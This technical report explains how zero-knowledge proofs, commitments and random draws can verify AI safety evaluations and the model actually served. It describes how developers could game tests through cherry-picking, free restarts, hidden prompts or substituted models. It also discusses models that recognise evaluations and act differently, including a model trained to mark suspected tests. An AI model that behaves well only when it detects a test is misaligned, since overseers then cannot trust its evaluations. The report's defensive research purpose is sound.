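Earlier systems had proved results for particular kinds of neural network. South and colleagues built a general system that converts any model saved in the standard ONNX file format into a circuit and makes a zero-knowledge proof for each test input. They measured image classifiers by their accuracy on handwritten digits. For a face-image generator, they proved which images it produced from chosen inputs, so that an inspector could look for undesirable ones. They also ran nanoGPT, a small language model, on a sample of HumanEval's programming tasks.

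| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit classifier | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s |
| Face image generator | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

At these speeds, proving a test of 1,000 images on the convolutional classifier takes about 52 minutes. nanoGPT outputs one token at a time, so proving a 200-token answer would take more than six days on one machine. The developer can run these proofs in parallel, since the model has already generated the whole answer. Sable now proves 4,096 tokens through a model 130,000 times as large as nanoGPT in 92.5 seconds, but it doesn't hide the weights.

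*zkLLMPoT* applies the probability rule to larger language models. The auditor chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable values, and the developer commits to the weights. The auditor then chooses the test sequences, which become public. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer can't train the model on these sequences. The developer proves the committed model's loss on them, and the auditor accepts the model if the loss is within the range.

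The auditor can change the purpose of the test by changing the last step of the circuit. A difference in loss between two groups of texts can serve as a fairness measure, and a very low loss on one private document suggests that the model memorised it. For a safety check, *zkLLMPoT* proposes measuring the loss on a set of refusals or toxic texts. The developer can also prove that training lowered the loss by including an earlier version of the model in the statement.

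To interpret a loss, an auditor needs to know what values to expect. *zkLLMPoT* cites published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced a model's loss on similar text from 1.32 to 0.99 per token, a difference that a proof could easily detect. An auditor would need a separate calibration set to decide which loss on refusals indicates a safe model.

For sequences of 512 tokens, *zkLLMPoT* gives proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Each time is the sum of separate benchmarks for each type of operation, run on synthetic numbers, so it is an estimate of how long a complete proof on real text would take.

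### Proving a sample of the answers

A developer may not have to prove every answer. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who wants to check a claimed rate, such as the share of answers that are harmless. Let g be the gap between a rate the auditor should accept and one the auditor should reject. An auditor working alone needs roughly 1/g² evaluations, or about 10,000 for a gap of one percentage point. With the developer's help, the auditor needs only about 1/g, or 100, while the developer does the other 10,000. (Both figures leave out a constant that depends on how much certainty the auditor wants.)

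In the simplest version, the auditor picks the inputs, the developer reports a result for each, and the auditor re-evaluates a random sample. The developer has to falsify at least 1% of the results to move the average by one percentage point. Each check therefore has at least a 1% chance of finding a false result, and 300 checks have at most about a 5% chance of missing them all. Couteau and colleagues prove that the number of checks cannot grow more slowly than 1/g.

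The auditor in their protocol queries the model directly. If the model is hidden, zero-knowledge proofs could replace those queries. The developer would commit to all the model's answers and prove that the whole test was marked correctly, which takes little computation. The auditor would then choose a random sample of the answers, and the developer would prove that the committed model produced them.

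In the earlier example of a test of 500 requests, the developer has to falsify ten answers to pass. If the auditor samples 150 answers, the chance of missing all ten is just under 3%, and the developer avoids 70% of the proving work. Sampling is much less useful for a test where a single harmful answer matters, because the same sample would miss one false answer 70% of the time.

Couteau and colleagues also consider a broader claim than a score on a fixed list, because their rate covers all the inputs that a source might produce. If the source is real conversations, the auditor still has to collect about 1/g² of them, even though it evaluates far fewer. If the source is a program that generates test questions from a seed, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g, but the result describes artificial questions, which may differ from what users ask.

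### The cost of a test suite

Sable takes 92,500 seconds, or about 25.7 GPU-hours, to prove a suite of 1,000 prompts, each with 4,096 tokens including the answer. At the price of $2.50 an hour that Solberg uses, this costs $64.

Sable can prove four texts together in 253 seconds, which would reduce the total to 17.6 GPU-hours and $44. However, the prompts in a batch must all be the same length, and so must the answers, which means a real test suite would not fit neatly into batches. The 1,000 separate proofs occupy about 132 GiB, and one processor core can check them in a little over five hours.

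Many tests have shorter prompts. Solberg's MMLU prompts average about 700 tokens, even with five worked examples in each. Shorter prompts take less computation to prove, but the computation does not fall in proportion to prompt length, because part of it depends only on the size of the model.

With FlashProve, a thousand multiple-choice questions of up to 1,024 tokens would fill 42 batches of 24 and take about 2.6 hours on one H100. The marking rule has to include a way to count responses where the model's greedy token is not one of the answer letters.

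A developer that can train a large model can easily afford these amounts. Even 10,000 prompts of 4,096 tokens would cost about $640 with Sable.

### How many proofs a commitment can support

For a hidden model, the number of proofs can be a tighter limit than their price. Sable stores the weights in columns and encodes each column so that it doubles in length. Any half of the encoded values are then enough to calculate the whole column. Each proof reveals the values at 153 random places out of about 4.2 million. According to Solberg, the expected fraction that an observer has seen after N proofs is:

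> 1 − e^(−153 × N / 4,194,304)

This fraction reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs, when the observer can solve for every weight. With one proof per prompt, a suite of 1,000 prompts would reach that number after 19 runs. A single run of all 14,042 MMLU questions would reveal about 40% of the encoded values. Limiting how many proofs each auditor receives would not help much, because several auditors could combine theirs.

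FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but Solberg notes that it can be used for at most 688,127 batches. This is probably because the commitment contains a fixed supply of random values to mask what each proof reveals. At 42 batches per run, the thousand-question test could run about 16,000 times, so testing alone is unlikely to exhaust the supply. But proofs for customers would use the same supply, and a popular service could exhaust it quickly. The developer would then have to make a new commitment and, for the earlier scores to remain valid, prove that it contained the same weights.

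### Keeping the questions secret

Sometimes the test itself has to be secret. South and colleagues suggest publishing a hash of the test set and moving the questions into the witness. The developer could then show that successive models improved on the same test without publishing it. But readers couldn't tell whether the questions were any good, since a model could get a perfect score on 500 trivial ones. To address this, an independent tester could write the questions and publish the hash, or the developer could give separate proofs of facts about the test set.

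This arrangement hides the questions from the public but not from the developer, who needs them to run the model and make the proof. A tester may want to hide them from the developer too, because questions about nuclear weapons might be classified and a developer who has seen a question can prepare its next model for it. In *zkLLMPoT*, the tester reveals the questions only after the developer has committed to the weights. This protects the current evaluation, but the tester needs new questions each time.

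The answer key is easier to protect, because the developer can prove to the tester that its model gave certain answers, and the tester can mark them in private. If the public also needs assurance, the tester can commit to the key and prove in zero knowledge that it marked the answers correctly.

Hiding the questions themselves requires running the model without either party seeing the other's secret. Secure two-party computation is a cryptographic method for doing this, but it requires encryption or an exchange of messages throughout the calculation. The developer would also have to prove that it had used the committed weights. For a model with tens of billions of parameters, this would probably take far more computation than an ordinary proof.

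Trusted hardware is a more practical choice. The developer and the tester would both load their secrets into a processor that runs the test in isolation and signs the score. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its security, which a cryptographic proof does not require.

A tester could also send the questions through an ordinary customer account. If the developer attached a proof to every reply, the tester would get proved answers without announcing a test. Proving every reply would be expensive for the developer, and it would not really hide the questions. The developer's servers would still receive them, and a series of questions about nerve agents is easy to recognise.

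## Committing to weights and tests before the evaluation

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2,000 of 10,000 test requests. Its developer runs all 10,000 in private, picks 500 of the 8,000 that received harmless answers, and proves that the model answered those 500 harmlessly. The proof is valid, but it gives a regulator no reason to think the model is safe, because the developer chose the requests after seeing the answers. Couteau and colleagues warn more generally that someone who controls an evaluation's data, metrics or settings can choose them so that the model passes.

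The protection comes from the order of the steps. The developer first commits to the model. A public random value then determines the test prompts, and the developer proves that the committed model produced the answers to them. Later, the developer proves that the answers given to customers came from the same committed model.

### Fixing the model before the draw

Before the developer commits to the weights, the parties agree on the number of prompts, the maximum answer length, the marking program and the pass mark. The tester commits to the pool from which the prompts will be drawn. A tester who could still edit the pool after trying the model might add prompts aimed at the model's weaknesses, or remove such prompts to help the developer.

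The developer has to commit to more than the weights, because Sable's integer model also depends on scales, shifts, biases and lookup tables. In Solberg's design, a registry publishes the weight commitment and a digest of all these constants. The server that answers requests supplies neither, because a server that supplied the digest could, for example, replace the SiLU table and run a different model with the committed weights. If the weights are hidden, Solberg suggests that the developer also prove once per release that every weight lies between −127 and 127, because the soundness argument assumes this.

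Fixing the integer conversion in advance also stops the developer from choosing a favorable version after seeing the test. The conversion uses a random rotation, and different rotations give slightly different integer models, so the developer could otherwise try a hundred and keep one that happened to pass.

The system prompt, which is the text that a developer places before each user's request, matters as well. A model that receives the instruction "refuse anything that mentions chemistry" during the test may pass and then behave quite differently without it. Solberg's verifier must receive the whole token sequence, and it rejects a proof that covers a hidden prefix. A developer who wants to keep the system prompt s secret could commit to it instead. For test prompts x₁ to xₙ, the statement would then begin:

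> There exist weights W, a system prompt s and random numbers ρ and ρ′ such that Commit(W, ρ) = C_W, Commit(s, ρ′) = C_s, and F(W, s followed by xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i.

Outsiders cannot read the system prompt, but they can check that customers' answers refer to the same C_s.

Once the registry has published the commitments, a public source of randomness selects the prompts. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery result or a random beacon, a service that regularly publishes a fresh random value. The parties can hash that value with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turn each hash into a position in the pool. This prevents the developer from adjusting the model to the selected prompts and the tester from picking them unfairly. The rules have to specify in advance which lottery draw or beacon output will be used, or someone could wait for a convenient one.

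Hashing the developer's own commitment would be a poor substitute here, as it would be for choosing which layers to check, because the developer could keep changing the commitment's random number until the hash selected an easy set of tests.

The developer then runs the committed model on the selected prompts and proves the score, which prevents it from inventing or editing answers. If the auditor plans to check only a sample of the answers, Couteau and colleagues' protocol needs fresh randomness for that choice, which the developer must not learn before reporting its results. (Where the model samples its answers, the sampling seed needs similar care.)

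### How many prompts to draw

If a fraction q of the pool triggers the bad behaviour, one random prompt misses it with probability 1 − q. The probability that n prompts all miss it is:

> (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Behaviour ten times rarer needs about ten times as many prompts for the same assurance. The costs below assume Sable's speed and price for texts of 4,096 tokens.

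| Share of the pool that triggers the behaviour | Prompts for a 5% chance of missing it | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.7 | $19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 77 | $190 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 770 | $1,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7,700 | $19,000 |

These numbers apply to a test that allows no failures. If the test allows up to two harmful answers, a model with q = 1% passes a 300-prompt test about 42% of the time. Reducing that chance back to 5% takes about 630 prompts.

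The fraction q is measured over the pool, whose prompts may differ from what users ask. A model that gives harmful answers only when a prompt contains a secret phrase has q = 0 if no prompt in the pool contains that phrase. The developer can also lower q without making the model much safer. If the pool is a public list of 10,000 prompts, the developer can train the model on all of them before committing to the weights, and the model will then pass on any prompts drawn at random from the list.

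The tester can prevent this by keeping the pool secret and committing to it with a Merkle tree. This is a tree of hashes whose top value commits to a whole list, and its maker can reveal single entries without revealing the rest. After the draw, the tester reveals only the selected prompts. With a pool of 100,000 prompts, each test of 300 exposes 0.3% of the pool, so the tester can use the rest for later models.

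If the program that generates the test is public, the developer can study it and train on its output, but everyone can reproduce the test from the random value. Couteau and colleagues show that the developer can then evaluate the model once and let any number of auditors check the result. The same prompts can be used with several marking rules, and the number of prompts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

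### From the tested model to the served model

A test score helps customers only if the tested model is the one answering them. When the developer attaches a proof to a customer's answer, the verifier compares the weight commitment in that proof with the one in the test result. A match shows that the same weights produced the answer and the test score.

Such proofs have only recently become practical for large models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is far faster, but proving still costs so much more than ordinary serving that few providers would want to prove every answer.

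Proving a sample of answers is enough if the provider cannot predict which ones a checker will choose. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) points out that a dishonest provider could send a checker's questions to the advertised model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Liu's scheme therefore requires the provider to commit to a record of its served output before the checker chooses which positions to open. The record is a compressed sketch of the model's internal features, which Liu uses in place of a zero-knowledge proof.

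The same order works with proofs. Each day, the provider could commit to all its answers in a Merkle tree, then use a public random value to choose 300 to prove. If another model wrote 1% of the day's answers, the sample would miss them all about 5% of the time, whether the service sent ten thousand answers or ten million. Customers would need a receipt to find their own answer in the tree. Otherwise the provider could fill the tree with answers from the tested model that it never sent to anyone.

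*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes random spot-checks that take little computation. They give less certainty about each answer but become more effective over many queries. If a check catches a substituted answer only one time in ten, there is about a 4% chance that thirty independent checks of substituted answers would all miss the substitution.

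A regulator may also want to know that a provider runs no unapproved model. Proofs about logged answers cannot show this, because the provider could run another model on other machines and leave its answers out of the log.

### Tests that the developer does not publish

Even a developer that commits in the right order can run many tests and publish only the proof of one that its model passed. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests will pass at least one about 64% of the time.

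A developer can also choose how to score a test. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives an example from Google DeepMind, which reported a score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, allowing one attempt at each task. When the company recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. A developer could prove either score, and a reader who saw only the lower one would think the model much less capable.

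A public register of planned tests would address both problems, much as clinical trial registers do in medicine. Before the random draw, the developer would enter the commitments, the marking program, the number of attempts, the pass mark and a deadline. If no proof appeared by the deadline, the register would record a failure. Readers could then see, for example, that a published pass was one of 20 attempts.

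They could also require a lower chance of error in each test. Couteau and colleagues note that a guarantee across several proofs requires a smaller error in each, such as the total permitted error divided by the number of proofs. For 20 planned tests, each may have a 0.25% chance of missing the behaviour, which keeps the total chance of a false pass within 5%. For q = 1%, each test then needs about 600 prompts instead of 300.

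The register cannot show tests that the developer runs privately before registering, but these do less harm. A developer might test 20 versions of a model and register the one that scored best. Some of that version's success may be luck, which should not be expected to carry over to the new random draw.

### What the commitment leaves out

Customers use a whole system, which may include extra instructions, filters and several models. These can matter a lot, as an incident with Anthropic's model Claude Fable showed in June 2026. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the model's system card announced a classifier to detect requests about developing frontier language models. The system would silently make Fable's answers to detected requests worse by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activations) or using a fine-tuned variant.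 After public criticism, Anthropic made the system visibly pass these requests to another model, Opus 4.8.

A proof that refers to the tested model's commitment would expose some of these changes. The committed circuit contains no step that adds a steering vector, so the provider could not normally prove the altered answer. A fine-tuned variant has different weights, so it needs its own commitment. The user can detect a changed prompt only if they see the full input or the circuit checks the prompt against a committed system prompt.

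If a service uses a filter to block harmful answers after the model writes them, testing the model alone will overstate the service's danger, while testing it with the filter will understate the danger if the developer later switches the filter off. The developer can avoid both errors by also committing to the filter and including it in the circuit. A commitment made before the test cannot include the outside material that tools such as web search bring in.

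Forethought proposes that companies publish "system specs", which describe how the whole deployed system behaves, alongside or instead of model specifications. A cryptographic version could be a list of commitments to every model, filter and system prompt, along with the rule that decides which of them handles a request. Any change to the list would call for a new test. At $19 for 300 prompts, testing a thousand fine-tuned variants on 300 prompts each would cost only about $19,000, though someone would still have to write prompts suited to each variant's use.

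The commitment also leaves open what kind of weights it contains. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that committed weights can pass verification without being a normally trained model of the declared size. Gong and colleagues discuss several extra conditions:

- The developer could prove structural facts about the weights, such as how sparse they are. This adds a proof for each weight matrix, and it may be very hard to show that the chosen facts rule out every possible construction.
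- Auditors could present difficult new prompts, temporarily disable parts of the model, or compare answers to reworded questions. These tests make cheating riskier but give no guarantee.
- Trusted hardware could monitor the computation, though attackers may exploit flaws in its firmware.

This problem is less serious than it sounds for a safety score, because the proved answers came from the weights, whatever they are, and customers' proofs refer to the same weights. It matters much more for a rule that depends on a model's size or on how much computation it uses.

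### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that leading models can tell evaluation transcripts from real use well above chance. It also reports UK AI Security Institute figures for two versions of Claude. When asked after a conversation whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the share of conversations in which the model mentioned this unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, so a developer who searched only for such remarks would have concluded that recognition was becoming rarer.

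The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In some of the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot remove this problem, because recognising the test is part of the computation that it proves. If the weights produce a refusal when a prompt looks like a test and a harmful answer when it looks like a real request, then F(W, x) is a refusal for every test prompt x. In the detection formula, q is zero for the pool even if it is high among real requests, so drawing more prompts from the pool does not help. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raised a similar objection to the published safety tests of Claude Opus 4 in *nostalgebraist's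 shortform*, arguing that a deceptive model might have produced the same results. The writer strongly doubted that the model was deceptive, but said that little of this doubt came from the report's evidence.

Adding a detector for test recognition to the circuit would require a reliable detection method, and Donnelly and colleagues found none among the current methods they tested. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they used to read the model's internal activations, including ten linear probes, reliably predicted when the symbol would appear, although the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

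Recognition also depended heavily on the form of the test. When a system prompt reminded the model of the rule, it put the symbol on 99.7% of its answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions but only 5% of its answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It marked about 15% of its answers to real users' messages. Requests that resemble ordinary use may therefore give a better picture of a model's behaviour than exam questions do.

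The auditor could run the safety test's marking program on the daily sample of customers' answers, as well as checking which model wrote them. The requests would contain no sign of a test, because the model writes each answer before anyone decides whether to check it. But dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use. If they make up one request in 10,000, a random sample of 300 will contain none 97% of the time. A committed classifier could pick out suspicious requests to sample from, but the sample would then leave out any dangerous requests the classifier missed. Customers would also have to let an auditor read some of their conversations, unless the marking took place inside the circuit.

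## Randomly sampled answers and the seed behind them

Under greedy decoding, a prompt has one answer, and one proof can establish it. Most chat services instead pick each token at random, according to probabilities computed from the model's scores. Sampling makes replies more varied and less repetitive, but it also means that a model can refuse a dangerous request once and give instructions when asked again.

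*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) found that many requests have a small but real chance of a harmful answer, even when the model refuses most of the time. If that chance is 0.1%, someone who sends the request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A useful safety claim about such a model is therefore about a rate, such as "it fails less than once in a thousand answers". That rate is a property of the probability distribution over all the answers the model could give, whereas a circuit proves single runs, each with particular random numbers.

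### Choosing a token with whole numbers

Sable turns each token's score into a whole-number weight. The highest-scoring token gets a weight of 4,096. A token that scores g lower gets 4,096 × e^(−g/T), rounded to the nearest whole number, where T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. A lookup table supplies these weights, and Z is their sum.

The random number comes from hashing the seed together with the token's position in the answer. Sable keeps 30 bits of the hash, which gives a whole number u from 0 to 2³⁰ − 1, and computes:

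> w = u × Z / 2³⁰, rounded down

The result, w, is a whole number from 0 to Z − 1. Sable divides this range into one interval per token, in order of token number, with each interval as long as its token's weight. It then chooses the token whose interval contains w.

Suppose three tokens have weights of 4,096, 1,024 and 256, so Z is 5,376. The first token gets the interval 0 to 4,095, the second 4,096 to 5,119, and the third 5,120 to 5,375. If u is 0.9 of the way through its range, w is 4,838 and Sable chooses the second token. At half the temperature, the weights would be 4,096, 256 and 16, and Z would be 4,368. The same u would then give a w of 3,931, which is in the first token's interval.

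The prover already knows which token Sable chose, so the circuit only has to confirm the choice. It adds up the weights of all tokens listed before the chosen one to get A, reads the chosen token's weight P, and checks that A ≤ w < A + P. In the first example, this is 4,096 ≤ 4,838 < 5,120. The product u × Z can approach 2⁶⁰, far above Sable's prime, so the circuit splits u and Z into 10-bit pieces and multiplies them by long multiplication with carries.

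Sampling this way adds little work. Greedy decoding already needs one check for each of the 152,064 tokens in the vocabulary. For each generated token, sampling adds a committed weight for every vocabulary entry and a few dozen other values and checks, compared with the roughly 39 million numbers the prover commits to per token in a long text. Solberg also confirmed on a small test model that the verifier rejects a proof whose tokens do not follow from the seed.

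### Checking a finished answer in one pass

As with greedy decoding, the circuit can check every token of a finished answer in one pass through the model, because the random number for each position depends only on the seed and the position. For a prompt of P tokens and an answer of G tokens, the pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the answer's last token is not an input to the model.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same shortcut without zero-knowledge proofs. Other machines that hold the model check a finished answer by rerunning it. According to the paper, this takes about 1% of the compute used for the original inference.

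The statement should include the stopping rule here too, because a developer could otherwise lower the measured failure rate by cutting answers short. Sable's rule also forbids tokens after a stop token, so the developer can't add a reassuring ending to a finished answer.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A developer who could choose the seed would try seeds until the model gave a harmless answer, then prove that answer. In Sable, the client therefore sends a nonce, a fresh random number of 256 bits, and the seed is a hash of four things:

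> seed = SHA-256(nonce, weight commitment, hash of the prompt, policy)

The policy consists of the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. The developer cannot predict the seed before the nonce arrives, but changing any of the seed's other inputs afterwards would produce a new seed. A developer who could still raise the maximum length from 1,024 tokens to 1,025, or alter one unimportant weight, could retry as often as it liked. The weights, the prompts and the policy must therefore all be final before the tester sends the nonce.

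The temperature in the policy should also match the one customers get. In the example above, halving the temperature reduces the third token's probability from 4.8% to 0.4%. If that token began a harmful answer, a test at the lower temperature would make the failure look 13 times rarer.

A test that draws many answers to the same prompt needs a different nonce for each one. With a single nonce, the model would give the same answer every time, and 1,000 copies of a harmless answer are no more evidence of safety than one. The tester can still send one number, which both sides can hash with 1, 2, 3 and so on to get the individual nonces.

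### Why free restarts spoil the claim

The nonce gives little protection if the developer can decline to answer. Solberg notes that a server could refuse requests until a fresh nonce produces a favorable seed. If a model fails 0.1% of the time, the chance that 1,000 answers contain no failures is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If the developer can blame a crash, abandon a bad run and ask for new nonces, the chance of getting at least one run without failures in ten tries is 99%.

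A developer with a worse model can still get a clean run by making more tries. At a failure rate of 0.5%, a run of 1,000 answers has no failures about once in 150 tries. The developer proves only the run it keeps, and proving an answer takes about 50 times as long as generating it, so the 150 tries take about three times as much computation as the one proof.

Restarting single answers is easier still. A model that fails 10% of the time needs only about 1,111 draws to produce 1,000 clean answers, so the developer would have to pass off only about 111 failed answers as crashes.

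Solberg suggests two defences. Clients can count refusals for each prompt, or they can send nonces only to a server that has committed to answering. In a safety test, the tester can combine these by counting every nonce that does not lead to a proof as a failure. Crashes happen, so the developer should be free to rerun an answer, but only with the same nonce. Because the integer model is exact, the rerun gives the same answer, which lets an honest developer recover from a crash without letting a dishonest one replace a bad answer.

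Testers can cheat too. A tester who wanted the model to look bad could send 10,000 nonces and publish only the harmful answers. If the weights were public, they could search on their own computer for a nonce that produces a harmful answer. Taking the nonces from a public beacon prevents this if the rules require a result for every nonce.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem in training. A developer can protect the people whose data it uses by adding random noise to the model, but if it could choose the noise itself, it could choose noise that protects nobody. The paper's protocol therefore makes the developer prove that the noise came from the required distribution. If the protocol uses a trusted public source of randomness, anyone can check the resulting transcript.

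If the developer and the tester have no beacon they both trust, they can make the seed together. The developer commits to a random number a, the tester replies with a random number b, and the developer reveals a. Both numbers then go into the hash. Neither party controls the result, because the developer fixed a before seeing b and the tester chose b without knowing a. However, the developer learns the seed first and could refuse to reveal a if the answer turned out badly, so a refusal must also count as a failure.

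FlashProve-Next also uses a nonce from each side, but does not impose this order. The server draws a new nonce for each attempt, and Song says the system does not prevent a provider from repeatedly redrawing its own nonce. This does little harm to a customer checking whether the provider substituted a cheaper model, but in a safety test it lets the provider restart without penalty.

### From proved answers to a failure rate

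The formula for missing a bad prompt in a random draw also applies to sampled answers. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent answers are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

> p = 3/n

A run of 1,000 answers with no harmful ones therefore supports a claim of "less than 0.3%" with 95% confidence. A claim of "less than 0.1%" takes about 3,000. If one answer in the run is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and if two are, it rises to 6.3/n.

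The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run. The probability that the tested model's failure rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely a rate that low seemed before the test.

A rate of one in a thousand still allows 1,000 harmful answers to a million dangerous requests. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take three million proved answers. With Sable, this would take about 77,000 GPU-hours and cost about $190,000. A large developer could afford this, but Sable's proofs would reveal secret weights in the first 1% of the test.

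The proofs establish that the committed model gave these answers with these seeds. Estimating a failure rate from those answers also requires conditions that the circuit does not check. The nonces must have been random and unknown to the developer when it made its commitments, and the published results must account for every nonce the tester issued. The hash must also behave like a source of independent random numbers, which cryptographers routinely assume of good hash functions.

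The meaning of the rate depends on how the tester chose the prompts. If all 3,000 answers are to one prompt, they bound the failure rate for that prompt. If each answer is to a different prompt drawn at random from a pool, they bound the average failure rate across the pool.

Mixing the two can be misleading. Suppose 1% of the prompts in a pool always get a harmful answer and the rest never do. A tester who draws 30 prompts and samples 100 answers to each has a 74% chance of drawing none of that 1%. All 3,000 answers will then be harmless, and the formula will give a rate below 0.1% when the true average is 1%. For a claim about the pool, n in the formula has to be the number of prompts drawn.

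### The missing tail

Sable rounds any token weight below one half to zero, so it never samples a token whose probability is less than about 1/8,192 (2⁻¹³) of the top token's.

Suppose that, after a dangerous request, the native model nearly always begins with "I" but begins with "Sure" once in 20,000 answers. In the integer model, the weight of "Sure" is 4,096/20,000, or about 0.2, which rounds to zero. The integer model would therefore never begin with "Sure", however many answers the tester drew, while the native model would do so about 50 times in a million answers.

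If a developer serves the integer model, the cutoff makes it slightly safer, because it applies to customers' answers too. Many services already cut off unlikely tokens with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%. But if the developer serves the native model without such a cutoff, the proved rate leaves out some of the rare failures that the test was meant to find.

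Finer weights would not fit in Sable's arithmetic. If the top weight were 16,384, the sum over the whole vocabulary could reach 2.5 billion, above Sable's prime of 2.1 billion. FlashProve-Next uses a top weight of 2⁴⁰, so its table goes down to about 2⁻⁴¹ of the top token's probability.

### Proving the probability of a particular text

Without sampling, the developer can prove how likely the model is to begin its answer with a harmful text that the tester supplies, using the probability rule from fixed test sets. If the text's first token has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and the next two have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is about 1 in 28,000. Showing by sampling that the rate is that low would take more than 80,000 answers without that text, while the direct calculation takes one run. The calculation also uses no seed, so the developer can't get a better result by rerunning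 it.

The circuit can also avoid Sable's cutoff by computing the logarithm of a token's probability. This logarithm depends on how far the token's score lies below the top score, which the integer model gives exactly, and on the logarithm of Z, which usually depends mostly on the likely tokens. The circuit therefore doesn't need to round an unlikely token's own weight.

The result covers only one exact wording, so it is a lower limit on the chance of harm. A high probability shows that the model is dangerous, but a low probability is weak evidence that the model is safe.

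Jones and colleagues compare three ways to measure the chance that a request gets harmful instructions:

- **The probability of one specific harmful sentence.** This takes a single pass but may not reflect how likely useful instructions are.
- **The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the words before it.** This takes no more computation, but it assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's reply.
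- **The share of sampled answers that contain the key word.** This is closest to the real question, and it takes by far the most computation.

They then use these probabilities to forecast how dangerous the worst request to a service will be. Let L be minus the natural logarithm of the harmful text's probability, so that a smaller L means more danger. They assume that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the L of the worst request by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an L of 16, a probability of about one in nine million, and the worst of 1,000 has an L of 12, or about one in 160,000. The factor is then 0.75, so after two more tenfold increases, the worst of 100,000 requests is forecast to have an L of 6.75, or about one in 850. In practice, they fit a line to the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

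Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the test requests, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

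A developer could prove the probabilities for 1,000 test requests, and anyone could then repeat the line fit, but the proof would not cover the forecast. The forecast assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test and that future requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it does not apply to attackers who adapt to the model's replies. A tenfold error is also too large for a strict pass mark, though the forecast could show which models need a longer test.

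*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt, in any wording, without drawing a huge sample. The tester makes an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations, then samples answers from that version. Each harmful answer is weighted by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. An answer with a probability of one in a million in the original and one in 100 in the unsafe version counts as 0.0001 of a harmful answer. With this method, 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

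To prove such an estimate, the developer could run each answer through both versions in the circuit. That would take about 1,000 runs, whereas bounding the same rate by ordinary sampling would take 30,000 clean answers. However, most estimates will be too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kinds of harmful answer that the original model gives. A developer that builds the unsafe version has a reason to build one like this, so the parties should agree on the method before the test.

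### Systems that leave the sampling unchecked or approximate

Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check sampling. A developer could privately generate thousands of answers and submit only harmless ones, so FlashProve can't support a claim about a failure rate.

FlashProve-Next does check the sampling. Its rule divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, picks one at random according to their total weights, then picks a token within that group by cumulative intervals, as Sable does. In Song's tests, the resulting probabilities were almost identical to those of ordinary sampling, and the rule slowed generation by 4% to 7%.

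However, the system publicly allows a share of tokens to break its rules, just under half by default. A developer can therefore still replace the first few tokens of a harmful answer with the start of a refusal.

Requiring every token to follow the rule would still leave the server some choice of token. Native arithmetic is inexact, so FlashProve-Next accepts any token the rule could have chosen if the scores were slightly different. Song estimates this margin at about 0.25% when the server computes the scores in 32-bit arithmetic and 8% to 24% in BF16.

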